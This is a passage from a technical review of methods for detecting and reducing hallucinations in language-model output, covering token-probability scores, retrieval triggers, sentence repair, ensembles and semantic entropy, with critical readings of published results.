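Part of Focus's lead comes from its choice of which words to score. Nouns, proper nouns and numbers make up about 40% of the words in the dataset, and roughly a third of these are hallucinated. A detector that flagged all of them without using probabilities would therefore be right about 33% of the time. That figure counts words, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 38% for entities, but it suggests that Focus's probabilities and penalty add less than they appear to in the table.

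The scores' errors fit this reading. Focus missed few false named entities but flagged many true ones, while among other words it missed many false ones and flagged few true ones. SAR missed many false names. In a biography of a politician named Diaz, for example, it gave low scores to the second "Santa Cruz", because deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the sentence's vector.

Correct names often get scores that suggest an error, for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. ChatGPT wrote that the actress Taral Hicks appeared in "A Bronx Tale", "Just Cause" and "Belly". Yeh and colleagues point out that these films could come in any order, so several titles are plausible after "films such as" and each has a fairly low probability. Focus flagged "A Bronx Tale", which was correct. The entity labels that Focus inserts don't help here, since the competing titles are all of the same type.

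All five scores did worst on the most accurate biographies. In the 54 biographies where fewer than 10% of entities were hallucinated, the best F1 was around 0.2. Some of that drop occurs because precision falls when errors are rarer. If its recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, Focus would catch four of six errors in 120 entities and raise about 21 false alarms, a precision of 16%.

### Errors near the end of a sentence

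In these biographies, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. The rate is low at the start partly because sentences in a biography tend to open with "he", "she" or the person's name, and the researchers assumed that pronouns were always correct. The increase from the middle to the end is harder to explain that way. A plausible reason is that sentences put their specific claims last.

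The proxies tend to give low probabilities to the first words of a sentence, where many continuations are possible, and higher probabilities to later words, when fewer are possible. Errors are less common early in a sentence, so most of the likelihood score's flags fall where there are fewest errors. Towards the end of a sentence, likelihood flagged a smaller share of the correct entities but missed a larger share of the errors.

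Focus missed fewer errors towards the end, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to its penalty for attending to doubtful earlier keywords. Their example is a sentence in which the footballer Fernandinho moves from a club in Brazil "to Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Likelihood was higher for "Fernandinho began" than for the name of the Ukrainian club, while Focus carried the penalty from "Ukrainian club" over to the words after it. The example is awkward because the well-known Brazilian midfielder of that name did join Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005. The biography may have been meant to describe someone else, or the label may be wrong.

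With Focus, false alarms also became more common towards the end of a sentence. This would be expected, because its penalty applies to true words too and accumulates from one keyword to the next.

Keyword selection alone might produce the same pattern. If names and dates cluster at the ends of sentences, a score that covers only those words will catch more errors and raise more false alarms there, with or without a penalty. Running Focus on the same biographies with the decay factor set to zero would show how much the penalty contributes to the pattern.

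### The first token of an error

Snel and Oh found that entropy helped detect a hallucinated phrase at its first token (an AUROC near 0.8) but hardly at all at later tokens. They tested four models, with between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated phrases for each, and the pattern held whether the phrase was the first, second or a later error in an answer.

The 0.8 is an average over a whole dataset. When computed within single answers, the AUROC for first tokens varied widely, so the signal is much less dependable for any one answer than the average suggests. The data also concern faithfulness to supplied documents, whereas the biographies test factuality.

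Averaging token scores over an entity dilutes the signal when most of the uncertainty is in one token. Suppose a false surname has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95. Its mean negative log-probability is 0.82, lower than the 0.92 of a true one-token surname with a probability of 0.4. Using the highest token score instead would give the false surname 2.30 and the true one 0.92. The averaging in *HalluEntity* may therefore have made likelihood and entropy seem less effective than they can be.

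Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use the highest token score in each entity because the error may be in only one token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". The apparent conflict with Snel and Oh comes from where the annotators start the phrase. "Born in" is true of everybody, so if the phrase were marked from the year onwards, the model's uncertainty would appear much nearer the beginning.

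### Larger scoring models

Using a larger proxy hardly helped. With Focus, Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.784 for the 8B version. Across all 17 proxies, Focus ranged from 0.744 to 0.785 and likelihood from 0.541 to 0.619. The best proxy for both likelihood and entropy was Microsoft's phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters. The one clear gain was with Google's Gemma 2, where the AUPRC of Focus rose from 0.281 with 9 billion parameters to 0.397 with 27 billion.

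Most of what makes a word improbable in a biography is the same for every model, although a larger model has learned more facts and should therefore give some false claims a lower probability. Yeh and colleagues had three open models write biographies, then compared each writing model's token scores with those of other models reading the same text. The correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 for log-probability and from 0.80 to 0.98 for entropy.

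They conclude that a proxy's uncertainty is a faithful substitute for that of the model that wrote the text. This is fair for text as a whole, but a correlation over all tokens mostly reflects ordinary words and could be high even if the two models disagreed about every false date. Oddly, phi-2 was also the best detector by the two measures compared, even though its scores agreed least with those of the models that wrote the text.

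### Names and dates in other long answers

The near-failure of log-probability on ChatGPT's biographies is partly specific to that test. Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with web search to label entities such as names, dates and citations. Function words did not count as entities. The probabilities came from the same model that wrote the text. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. The linear probe is a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, here to recognise hallucinated entities.

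| Score | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.760 | 0.651 | 0.902 |
| Token entropy | 0.742 | 0.665 | 0.938 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.918 |

Log-probability did far better on the long factual answers than on the biographies, where it reached 0.57. Obeso and colleagues changed the text, the scoring model, the definition of an entity and the way of combining token scores together, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

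The contrast between long and short answers comes from a single study and is more informative. Entropy beat the linear probe on trivia questions, which have one answer to score, but fell well behind it in long text. Using a larger model did not solve the problem here either, since log-probability and entropy each had an AUROC of only 0.71 on Llama 3.3 70B's own long factual answers.

Some of the errors in these figures come from the labels. When the researchers planted 904 false details in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. These labeling errors tend to lower every AUROC, though probably less for the probe, because it was trained on labels with the same faults.

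The probe isn't yet reliable enough to use alone. At a threshold that falsely flags one correct entity in ten, it caught 59% of the hallucinated entities in the long factual answers, compared with 36% for log-probability. Researchers have since trained separate detectors to mark individual tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes this approach for errors in mathematical solutions.

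### Ranking whole answers

Focus's advantage over simpler scores largely disappears when the task is to rank whole answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that Focus did worse than perplexity in tests on twelve datasets, and the table shows the mean prediction rejection ratio across those datasets for each model.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Falcon 3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
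| Perplexity | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| Focus | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.392 | 0.278 |
| SAR | 0.285 | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.299 | 0.259 | 0.332 | 0.254 |

Focus beat perplexity only with Gemma 2 9B, by 0.392 to 0.385, and perplexity would be very slightly ahead without one dataset of medical questions. The methods rank in the same order by average AUROC across models and kinds of task, with perplexity at 0.710, Focus at 0.680, SAR at 0.673 and CCP at 0.665. The version of SAR tested here samples several answers and takes about nine times as long as generating one.

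These results are compatible with those on biographies. In a long biography, Focus gains a lot by ignoring function words and can carry uncertainty from one sentence to another. Many of the answers in the broader test were at most 20 tokens long, so Focus had little to ignore or carry forward. Its worst result, 0.037 against 0.400 for perplexity, was with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where answers were limited to three tokens and may have contained no keyword.

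## Checking doubtful words before the model writes on

Unlike Focus, which only scores finished text, some systems interrupt the model while it writes, check or replace the doubtful part, and let the model continue from the corrected text. This is most useful if early errors lead to later ones. Systems that use token probabilities to decide when to interrupt can catch the first error only if those probabilities indicate doubt.

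### False explanations for wrong answers

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for false claims that a model makes only because of what it has already written. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: one on whether a number was prime, one on whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university, and one on whether a list of flights connected two cities.

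These questions are hard to answer without working through them, but both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that answer was wrong, they followed it with a false explanation. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,791 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 751. The researchers then asked about each false claim in a separate conversation, where GPT-4 correctly said that 9,791 is not divisible by 13.

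| Questions | ChatGPT, wrong answers | ChatGPT, false claims rejected separately | GPT-4, wrong answers | GPT-4, false claims rejected separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

When a model makes a claim that it rejects when asked directly, it probably does so because it has already written "No" and the most probable continuation is a reason for "No". A lack of knowledge can't easily explain such a claim.

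The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages. All the questions in a set had the same right answer, so the error rates partly reflect which word each model tended to start with. The numbers were all prime, so "no" was also the right answer to every question about a factor, and a model that tended to answer "no" would have appeared to recognise its mistakes. The study has no matching test with true claims.

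Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining mistakes, 55 still involved a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for these models, so the experiment can't show whether the first "Yes" or "No" would have looked doubtful.

### Search, repair and continue

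In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a system that checks each sentence before the model writes the next. They had GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each article against the web. Without the system, 47.5% of the sentences were wrong.

The system works as follows:

1. The model writes a sentence and then lists its key concepts. In a sentence about the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler, these included "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
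2. The system scores each concept by its least probable token and selects the concepts with low scores.
3. Starting with the lowest score, the model turns each selected concept into a question, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
4. The system searches the web, and the model answers the question from the results.
5. If the check fails, the model rewrites the sentence using what the search found. Here it changed the birthplace to Austin, Texas.
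6. The system adds the sentence to the article, and the model writes the next one.

The lowest probability worked better than an average, which can hide a single doubtful token, but it was still a weak signal. The lowest probability among a sentence's concepts had an AUPRC of 0.623 for finding wrong sentences, compared with 0.568 for the lowest among all its tokens and about 0.475 for chance. Concepts with higher probabilities were wrong less often, but the plotted error rate never fell below about 30%.

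Web search found most of the errors but also raised many false alarms. The table compares these results with those from asking the model the same questions without a search.

| Check | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, web search | 87.7% | 31.7% |
| Concepts, no search | 45.9% | 25.0% |
| Sentences, web search | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| Sentences, no search | 63.8% | 38.6% |

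These figures come from checking every concept, not only the doubtful ones. They therefore measure how well the search works, but not how well probabilities identify which concepts to check. Checking fewer concepts takes less work but can't find more errors.

Of every 100 sentences that the web search flagged, 71 were wrong, and the rewriting step corrected 41 of them (57.6%). Of the other 29, which were right, it made about one wrong (3.06%), although the paper's abstract states that repairs introduce no new hallucinations. The detection results also imply that about 62 of the 100 flagged sentences should have been wrong, not 71, and the paper does not explain the difference.

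With the full system, the share of wrong sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. This is a larger fall than the separate results would predict, since finding 86% of wrong sentences and repairing 57.6% of those would remove only about half the errors and leave a rate of about 25%. The method is designed so that the model builds later sentences on corrected text, which may explain the rest of the improvement. But the system can also keep the search results in the prompt while the model writes the next sentence, and that could prevent errors by itself. Repairing the same articles only after the model had finished them would help separate these explanations.

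Varshney and colleagues also found that a sentence was more likely to be wrong if an earlier one in the article was. They concluded that hallucination causes further hallucination, but a difficult topic could produce several errors even if none caused another. The snowballing experiment is better evidence that one error causes another, because it compares the same claim with and without the wrong answer before it.

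Two smaller tests gave similar results. On 50 sentences by Vicuna-13B, an open model, the error rate fell from 56% to 18%. On its own, GPT-3.5 answered 54% of 50 questions that each required linking several facts incorrectly. Its error rate was 38% with search results for the question and 26% with the full system, a difference of only six questions.

### Retrieving documents when a word looks doubtful

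A simpler approach skips the check and gives the model more information whenever it assigns a low probability to a token. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed such a method, called FLARE, in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The model drafts its next sentence, and if every token's probability is above a threshold, the system keeps the draft. Otherwise, the system uses the draft to search for documents, and the model rewrites the sentence with those documents in its prompt.

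An error in the draft can make a search return irrelevant pages. If the draft says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may return pages about Pennsylvania. FLARE therefore removes the words the model gave low probability from the query, or searches with a question that those words would answer.

With GPT-3.5, FLARE answered 51.0% of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA correctly, compared with 39.4% when the system retrieved documents once at the start and 28.2% with no retrieval. Most of this gain came from searching with the upcoming sentence, because doing so for every sentence, whatever its probabilities, already scored 48.8%. Low probabilities were useful mainly for cleaning up the query and avoiding unnecessary searches.

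Those searches take time and can also lower accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, accuracy was 72.9% without retrieval and 68.6% with one retrieval at the start. FLARE reached 77.3%, but its accuracy fell when it retrieved for more than half the sentences. It gave no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short dialogue replies and one of long explanations.

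Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, argue that a single doubtful token often comes too late, after the model has already started to go wrong. Their method, ETC, looks for sudden changes in token entropy. Leaving out common function words, it calculates

$$\Delta^2 H_i=H_{i+2}-2H_{i+1}+H_i$$

and retrieves documents if the size of this number, after some smoothing, passes a threshold. Entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 give 1.0, which could trigger a retrieval. Entropies of 2, 2 and 2 give zero, so the method ignores doubt that is high but steady. A sharp fall in entropy can also trigger it.

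ETC is among the better-tested recent triggers, having been tested on six question sets. The table shows average scores on four of them, which combine accuracy with word overlap, and the average number of retrievals per question. DRAGIN is an earlier method that combines entropy with attention.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B | Retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.257 | 0.310 | 0.285 | 0 |
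| One retrieval at the start | 0.271 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 1 |
| FLARE | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.217 | 1.59 |
| DRAGIN | 0.307 | 0.320 | 0.355 | 3.31 |
| ETC | 0.344 | 0.420 | 0.376 | 1.29 |

ETC had the best average with every model and retrieved less often than the other two triggers. FLARE did worse than using no retrieval with these models, despite its success with GPT-3.5.

Three experts reviewed 100 questions and judged that ETC still retrieved too late in 22% of cases, compared with 33% for DRAGIN. They also judged 79% of ETC's retrievals and 95% of DRAGIN's to be redundant, meaning the model could have answered correctly without them. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers a likely reason. High entropy can come from missing knowledge or from having several suitable ways to word the text, and documents help only with missing knowledge.

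ETC's lead over a single initial retrieval was not consistent in a later test. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the methods' published code on two question sets with three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. ETC beat a single initial retrieval in two of the six comparisons, and FLARE and DRAGIN did so in none. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so their choice of test may have favoured it, but the result suggests that a trigger tuned on one model may not transfer to another.

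In the same paper's tests on biomedical questions, FLARE raised the accuracy of the smallest OLMo 2 model from 55.2% to 63.4%, but used 517 tokens per question, compared with 40 for answering directly. ETC used only 59 tokens and scored 55.0%, so it saved tokens mostly by retrieving too rarely to help.

Systems from 2026 decide at different points whether to retrieve evidence. *L-RAG* (2026) averages entropy over the first few tokens of an answer. If the average is above a threshold, it retrieves documents and restarts the answer. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) has the model answer first and retrieves only if the answer's probability is low. *OSCAR* (2026) is for diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. It generates several versions in parallel, erases the positions where entropy across the versions is high, and has the model fill them in again using retrieved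 evidence. It reduced hallucinations on four datasets, but generating several versions multiplies the computation.

### Changing the choice of words without looking anything up

Some methods use doubt to steer the writing without consulting an outside source. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suspected that an unsure summarising model falls back on words that are common in general, whatever the document. Their method leaves the model alone when entropy is low. When entropy $H_i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, it scores each candidate token $v$ by

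$$\log P(v\mid x,w_{<i})-\lambda\log P(v\mid w_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the document and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The second probability comes from a language model that has not seen the document. Subtracting it favours words that the document makes more likely.

The threshold was a reasonable way to catch the start of an error. In one of the two models tested, entropy averaged 3.11 at the first token of a hallucinated passage, 2.45 at its later tokens, and 2.39 at faithful tokens. Snel and Oh later found the same pattern in chat models.

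The effect on the summaries was much less clear. One automatic measure of factuality rose slightly, from 0.155 to 0.167 for the first model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for the second. Another fell, from 0.221 to 0.193 and from 0.232 to 0.227 respectively. The researchers trust the first measure more because its detector was trained on the same kind of summary, but without human judgements there is little reason to believe the method reduced hallucinations.

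Choosing among complete replies had a larger effect. In *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that are given a text and should base their replies on it. They sampled five replies and continued the conversation from the most confident one, meaning the one with the highest length-normalised log-probability.

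For GPT-2 small with one common sampling method, the share of faithful replies rose from 83.4% to 95.6% on the FaithDial dataset, from 32.1% to 46.3% on CMU-DoG and from 12.4% to 16.5% on TopicalChat. The share rose in 30 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and decoding method. It fell in the other six by at most 2.6 points, and five of those six used beam search, where the candidates are probably more alike. Xiao and Wang's uncertainty-aware beam search barely changed the results.

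The gains are surprising because log-probability correlated only weakly with hallucination (−0.17 to −0.27, depending on the model). But ranking five replies to the same message is easier than comparing replies to different messages, because the topic and source text are the same. Selection may also have removed some of the errors caused by random sampling, which sometimes picks an improbable word.

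Wan and colleagues used a classifier to judge faithfulness and did not report how informative the chosen replies were. A bland reply can be both probable and faithful, and penalising uncertainty had already made image captions more generic. Choosing the most probable of the five replies also does not help if they all contain the same mistake.

### Confident first errors

Like the Focus penalty, a trigger based on uncertainty misses errors to which the model assigns high probability. If the model gives a false birthplace a probability of 0.99, the system doesn't search, and the model keeps writing.

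Min, Zhang and colleagues found a case where a model using DRAGIN named the wrong film director, Mario Camerini, with little uncertainty, while DRAGIN's trigger treated "II", copied from the question, as doubtful. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) reports that models are overconfident about the tokens that begin an error, which makes their own assessments ineffective. These results are compatible with the finding that entropy is higher on average at the start of a hallucination, since some errors can be confident even if most are not.

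The system might catch the false birthplace if it checked every concept, as Varshney and colleagues did to measure detection. But the probabilities would then no longer reduce the number of checks.

*QuCo-RAG* ignores the model's probabilities and instead counts how often names appear in a training collection of about 4 trillion tokens. It retrieves documents before the model answers if the names in the question are rare. It also retrieves documents and rewrites a sentence if the sentence links two names that never appear near each other in the collection. On OLMo 2, this beat the best competing method by 5.3 to 12.0 percentage points. The method can catch a confident error about an obscure film, but probably not a popular misconception. Thomas Edison and the telephone presumably appear together in many documents, so a sentence crediting him with inventing it would pass the check.

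### When a repair does more harm than good

Needless repairs did little damage in the GPT-3.5 articles because nearly half the sentences were already wrong. If a more accurate model wrote 1,000 sentences, 20 of them wrong, and the web search and rewriting performed as they did for Varshney and colleagues, the system would flag about 17 wrong sentences and repair 10. It would also flag about 470 correct sentences and damage 14, leaving about 24 wrong sentences instead of 20.

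At those rates, rewriting reduces the number of errors only if more than about 5% of the flagged sentences are wrong. Checking only doubtful concepts should help, because it sends fewer correct sentences for rewriting. The 3.06% damage rate counts only sentences that became false. In one repair, the model had written that a "Harry S. Kennedy" was the 35th US president, and the system changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but no longer about the subject of the article.

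*SpanUQ* (2026) recommends rewriting only the doubtful words, since regenerating a whole answer can spoil claims that were already correct. A system can also check each rewrite before accepting it. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model proposed 1,686 rewrites of suspect claims, and 773 of them failed the final check.

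## Disagreement among models and among repeated answers

Disagreement within Xiao and Wang's five-member ensembles was a modest sign of error in captions, but hardly anyone can afford to train a large language model five times. Researchers therefore get varied predictions more cheaply, by slightly altering one trained model or by sampling several answers from it and comparing them.

### Four members that share one set of weights

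Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, built a four-member ensemble from a single copy of Mistral 7B, an open model. Member $i$ gets its own version of each weight matrix:

$$W_i=U\odot(r_i s_i^{\top})$$

$U$ is the matrix that all members share, $r_i$ and $s_i$ are member $i$'s two vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Each member therefore rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix differently. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the shared version needs 16.8 million numbers plus about 33,000 for the vectors of all four members, compared with 67 million for four separate copies. The vectors start at random values around 1, because values near 0 would erase what Mistral had already learned.

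The researchers then fine-tuned the ensemble on 40,000 examples. They updated the shared matrix with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which learns a small correction to the original weights. They calculated total and aleatoric uncertainty from the members' predictions, using the same split as Xiao and Wang. They then trained a classifier to recognise hallucinations from both kinds of uncertainty at the first token and the average of each over the answer.

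One test used SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. Any reply to these questions other than "I don't know" counted as a hallucination. Another test used wrong answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best of five types of classifier. The last column is for models trained only on answerable questions.

| Source of variation | Unanswerable questions | MMLU | Unanswerable, without such training |
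|---|---|---|---|
| Four members, shared weights | 97.8 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
| Four members, separate LoRA corrections | 92.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Four sampled answers, one model | 92.1 | 69.6 | 62.2 |

The 97.8% came from a test in which every question was unanswerable, so a program that only checked whether the reply was "I don't know" would have scored 100%. On MMLU, the shared-weight ensemble answered 56.7% of questions correctly, so labelling every answer as right would have scored about 57%. The detector scored 11 points higher than that, and sampling four answers from one model scored slightly higher still. Separate LoRA corrections gave the best MMLU detector but lowered the model's own accuracy to 44.6%.

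It is also unclear how much the members' disagreement contributed. Arteaga and colleagues left epistemic uncertainty out of the classifier because adding it reduced accuracy, probably because it was correlated with the other inputs. The classifier could still recover it by subtracting aleatoric from total uncertainty. But Arteaga and colleagues also acknowledge that the members were not diverse enough to test whether epistemic uncertainty corresponds to factual errors.

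One example fits the earlier finding that uncertainty is concentrated where an error starts. When the researchers asked for a park near Vistula Street, the ensemble answered "Park Skaryszewski", which, according to the passage, is on the bank of the river Vistula. Token entropy was 2.02 bits at the first token, never rose above 0.56 bits afterwards, and was zero for the last four tokens.

The ensemble's main advantage is that it needs little compute. It can be trained and run on one A40 graphics card, and one pass through the model gives all four members' predictions.

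### Noise in a model's activations

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (ICLR 2026), Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) use noise injection, which requires no training. They add small random numbers to a model's internal activations while it generates text, which has roughly the same effect as changing some of its weights.

For each answer, the method draws one vector of random numbers between 0 and a maximum $\alpha$ and adds it to the activations in roughly the top third of the model's layers. It uses the same vector in all those layers and for every token, because independent noise in different layers can partly cancel out. The model then samples its answer at a temperature of 0.5. After ten answers, the method computes the entropy of the final answers' frequencies and treats the most common one as the model's answer.

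Monte Carlo dropout, which Guerreiro and colleagues used for translation, is a less natural choice for large language models because developers train many of them without dropout. When Liu and colleagues switched off 1% of the values in a model's upper layers, its accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With added noise, accuracy was 70.8%.

The table compares AUROC for ten ordinary samples and ten samples with noise. GSM8K contains word problems, CSQA multiple-choice commonsense questions, and TriviaQA factual questions.

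| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

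Noise helped in nearly every case, but the average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K and 0.011 on TriviaQA. The paper suggests that uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a worked solution, and a trivia answer has few steps. Noise therefore helped less with short factual answers, where a false name or date is the main worry.

The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each model and dataset using labelled questions, and the best value varied from 0.01 to 0.11. When they used one setting for all three datasets with Llama 3.2 3B, the gain on GSM8K shrank from 0.062 to 0.034. Adding noise did not noticeably slow ordinary sampling, but the method still has to generate ten answers.

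### Variance at each token position

A third method compares log-probabilities across sampled answers without changing the model. Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, samples $n$ answers to a prompt and calculates, for each position $t$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_t^{(j)}-\mu_t\bigr)^2$$

where $\ell_t^{(j)}$ is the log-probability of the token at position $t$ in answer $j$, and $\mu_t$ is the average over the answers. The method flags a position if the variance exceeds 0.5.

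The method can fail because position $t$ in one answer need not correspond to position $t$ in another. Suppose two answers begin with "Paris", to which the model gave a probability of 0.9, and a third begins "The capital is Paris", where "The" had a probability of 0.1. The variance of the log-probabilities at the first position is 1.07, so the method flags that position even though all three answers agree, and it then compares unrelated words at later positions.

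The opposite error is also possible, because the formula uses only the tokens' probabilities, not the tokens themselves. If three answers give three different years, each with a probability of 0.3, the variance is zero. Sarti and colleagues avoided both problems in translation by keeping the wording fixed and varying the model.

Kumar used 100 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, with passages cut to 300 characters and three sampled answers per question. The method flagged 72.4% of tokens from GPT-Neo 125M, 64.8% from Falcon 1B and 26.8% from Mistral 7B. These percentages are only the shares of tokens above the threshold, though the paper calls them hallucination rates. Without token labels, Kumar could not calculate AUROC or show that the flagged tokens were wrong. The paper also reports a rate of about 60% for Mistral with a single sampled answer, which is impossible under its own formula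 because the variance of one number is zero.

The method takes little compute, needing three answers and, in these tests, two T4 graphics cards. Kumar acknowledges that it works poorly on short or nearly deterministic answers.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy solves the problem of varied wording by comparing whole answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it as follows:

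1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other: if the first is true, the second must be true, and the reverse. A language model judges this with the question in view, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can match.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
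4. Take the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

Here $P(c\mid x)$ is group $c$'s share of the total probability. If a service does not provide probabilities, a "discrete" version uses the fraction of answers in each group instead and performs about as well.

The paper mentions a model that sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. Suppose seven of ten answers name G12C, each in different words, and three name G12D. The discrete version gives

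$$-(0.7\log 0.7+0.3\log 0.3)=0.61 \text{ nats}$$

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, each time in different words. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it is zero if all ten mean the same thing. If seven share one meaning and three share another, it is 0.61 nats, even if the seven are wrong and the three are right, because the score depends only on how many answers fall in each group.

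Across the 30 combinations of models and question sets in the main tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the sampled sequences and 0.687 for a correctness probe. The probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true scored 0.698. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

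The grouping can wrongly separate compatible answers. In one example, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The year alone does not entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly signalled doubt.

Grouping also adds computation. Each new answer must be compared in both directions with one member of every existing group, so ten answers that all differ require 90 entailment judgements. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, wrote six questions about each and sampled three new answers to every question, for a total of 18 extra answers per claim. SelfCheckGPT uses a similar procedure but compares whole passages instead of answers to specific questions.

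### How semantic entropy compares with simpler scores

Semantic entropy is still a strong method for short factual questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that it was the best single method by all four measures on TriviaQA and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. All the methods did much worse on a third dataset, which contains medical questions.

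Other comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested a Llama model on three question sets, with a language model judging which answers were right. The average AUPRC was 0.729 for semantic entropy, 0.739 for perplexity and 0.754 for answer length, which can be measured without a model. In Liu and colleagues' TriviaQA test, the AUROC was 0.793 for ordinary length-normalised entropy and 0.757 for semantic entropy. These results are a reason to check whether ten samples and the entailment judgements improve on a score that needs no extra model runs before adopting them.

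*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that semantic entropy has become less effective as newer models write longer sentences, because it ignores how similar two groups of answers are. If ten long answers each add a different harmless detail, no two entail each other, so each forms its own group and the score reaches its maximum, just as it would for ten contradictory answers. The paper's alternative measures how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups.

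### When every answer repeats the same error

Sampling shows what else one model might have written. Noise and shared-weight ensembles produce answers from nearby models, which shows whether the answer would stay the same after a small change in the weights. The two kinds of variation partly overlap. For Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, answer entropy from sampling alone had a correlation of 0.58 with answer entropy from noise alone.

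Comparing repeated answers and comparing models can both miss a confident error. If a model gives a false birthplace a probability of 0.99, ten samples will all repeat it about 90% of the time, and their semantic entropy will then be zero. If the other 0.01 belongs to one rival name, the false name's logit is 4.6 higher, and small changes to the weights alter the preferred answer only if they close that gap. Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model will probably share the error too.

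In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make what they call self-consistent errors, where the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing as that answer. On science and trivia questions, these errors stayed about as common, or became slightly more common, as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Other errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of all errors.

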